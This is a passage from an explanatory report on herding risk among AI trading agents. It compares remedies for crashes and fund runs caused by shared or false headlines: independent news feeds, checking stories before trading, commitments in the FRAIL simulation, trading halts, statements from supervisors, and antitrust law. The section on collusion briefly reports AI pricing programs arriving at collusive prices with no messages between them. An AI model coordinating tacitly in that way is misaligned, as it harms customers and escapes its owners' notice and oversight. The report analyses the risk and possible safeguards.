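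Using different sources could keep agents from all seeing that story, but would make them somewhat less accurate. Suppose the fund's ten agents use one feed that misleads them all on 5% of days. If they switch to ten separate feeds that are each wrong on 10% of days, every agent makes twice as many mistakes. But if the mistakes are independent, four or more agents withdraw wrongly on only 1.3% of days. If each feed were wrong on 30% of days, this would happen on 35% of days, so separate feeds can be worse than a shared one if they are inaccurate enough.

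Separate sources also weaken a storm headline as a coordination signal. If every agent received a random third of the day's stories, the chance that another agent had read the headline would be one in three, just below the roughly 35% at which leaving the fund becomes worthwhile. But each agent would miss two thirds of the real news.

Private randomness made pairs of agents act less alike in the minority game but did not stop a larger group from crowding together. Kohli's version, which adds random errors to agents' opinions, did not help because the errors largely cancel out across many clients and leave the shared part of their opinions unchanged. It also made each client pay for extra trades. With the largest errors, portfolios turned over about 11 times a year instead of once.

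### Checking the news

False headlines are easier to deal with than shared opinions, because agents can check a story before they trade. But Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none of them both traces where a story came from and looks for confirmation elsewhere. A reliable date would have exposed the old story about United Airlines. Counting news outlets would have helped less with the false tariff report, because Reuters had copied CNBC, so an agent also has to check whether its sources are independent.

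Checking a report takes time, and the trader who waits bears the cost. Suppose one report in ten is false. A trader who acts at once gains 1% if the report is true and loses 5% if it is false, for an average gain of 0.4%. A trader who waits for confirmation loses nothing on false reports but gains only 0.3% on true ones, for an average gain of 0.27%. Each trader therefore does better by acting at once, even though prices would swing less if everyone waited.

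Better checks would not prevent a run on the fund after a storm headline, because the headline is true.

### Commitments to stay

Commitments could prevent that run. Suppose six of the ten agents publicly bind themselves to stay in the fund. Each of the other four then knows that at most three others can leave, so staying pays 10 whatever the others do. The storm headline no longer gives these four a reason to leave, although they are still free to.

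Fu and colleagues tested commitments in FRAIL, their simulation of bank runs, debt rollovers and crowdfunding, and compared three arrangements:

- **Paid commitments:** The bank offers depositors money for a promise to stay, which they cannot withdraw. It pays only if it survives.
- **Unpaid agreements:** The bank asks depositors to promise to stay. They can leave after giving one round's notice.
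- **Coalitions:** Depositors form their own group, see how much the other members have committed, and vote on whether to tell outsiders. They can leave with notice but cannot rejoin.

The simulator enforced the promises, and borrowers, lenders and investors had similar options in the other two situations. The table shows how many of 35 runs failed:

| Situation | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
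|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 27 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Debt rollover | 29 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| Crowdfunding | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Coalitions cut bank failures from 77% of runs to 26%. Paid commitments helped the banks less because the promised payments became debts, which weakened the bank they were supposed to protect. Banks therefore offered payments sparingly, and fewer depositors committed.

The benefit also depended on the model. With coalitions, the bank survived all 25 runs using five of the models, but only one of the ten runs using the two GPT models.

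Early commitments seemed to matter most. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. This doesn't prove that early commitments caused success, since more patient agents would probably both commit early and stay longer. But depositors outside a coalition were much less likely to withdraw than depositors in runs without commitments.

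The main drawback of coalitions is that agents can't leave quickly if the bank turns out to be unsound. FRAIL does not measure this, because its bank could always survive if depositors stayed. Coalitions also require agents to communicate, so agents that only read a feed would need a platform to record and enforce their commitments.

### Trading halts

Trading halts are meant to interrupt a price spiral. American exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. Wang and Saxena included this pause in their simulated market, but it was not triggered in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. The crash was probably too quick to trigger it, since all the agents sold within one decision cycle.

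Two other controls did prevent the headline crashes. One froze orders without waiting for a language model to respond, and the other enforced strict loss limits outside the model. They also stopped agents from deepening a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010. None of the 15 designs describes such a freeze, and none of the seven with published code enforces a loss limit outside the model. However, a loss limit that works by selling could cause the problem Kohli describes if many firms choose the same level.

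A common objection to halts is that a known halt level can lead traders to sell before the market reaches it. Suppose trading stops when the market has fallen 7%, and it has already fallen 6%. A trader who needs cash today can sell a share now for $94. If the trader waits, they expect to get $97 if there is no halt, but only the equivalent of $89 if there is one, because of the cost of borrowing until trading resumes. Selling now is better if the chance of a halt is above 37.5%.

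That chance depends on how many others sell, so traders near the halt level are in a coordination game much like the fund's. If each expects the others to rush to sell before the halt, their selling can trigger it. Kohli's simulation has a halt at 7%, but its agents don't anticipate it, so it cannot test this objection. A cap on the agents' trading volume would at least not be tied to a fixed price, though traders might still rush to trade before the cap applied.

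### What have supervisors said?

Financial supervisors have begun to study these risks, but their recent statements contain more questions than requirements. Sarah Breeden (2026), deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in her speech *Agents of change* that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could make markets more volatile under stress. She said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

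The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which design features of agents cause herding. Breeden said the work could also explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals, and whether markets need "kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In April, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

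Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically supervise every action. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that people cannot oversee agents at machine speed, and that competition rewards firms that stop trying to do so. They want authorities to build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of financial firms, and set up crisis support that starts automatically.

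The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, opened a consultation in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI, according to Breeden's speech. Kohli notes that the Board and the International Monetary Fund both identified herding and concentration as risks in 2024. None of these statements requires firms to vary their agents' timing, models or selling rules. Wang and Saxena cite a US survey in which 72% of banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for AI models.

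Supervisors would also need to decide what to measure. Across 240 simulated markets, Kohli found that the concentration of model providers did not help predict later tail liquidation. An index based on the agents' combined trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation. Platforms could calculate the agents' combined trading without revealing any client's trades, but nobody has tested the index on a real market.

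### Why rules against collusion fit poorly

Competition law usually does not cover accidental coordination. Its ban on competitors agreeing to act together generally requires evidence of an agreement or understanding between them, and companies that merely react in the same way to the same public facts have usually not broken it.

Danielsson and Uthemann point out that AI systems can coordinate through shared data and similar training without explicit collusion. They cite an experiment in which learning programs arrived at collusive prices by observing market prices. An investigator would find no messages between such programs, and their owners might not know about the coordination. There would be no secret agreement for a court to end, and it could hardly order companies to stop reading the news.

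A run on the fund is even further from what these rules cover, because its ten agents all lose by leaving together, whereas members of a cartel gain at their customers' expense.

Rules against agreements could hinder some remedies. If trading firms arranged among themselves to sell at different times, they would be discussing their trading plans with competitors. A regulator or trading platform could assign the delays instead. The British charger rule similarly sets a requirement for each device, so an inspector can check a charger without proving that anyone made an agreement.
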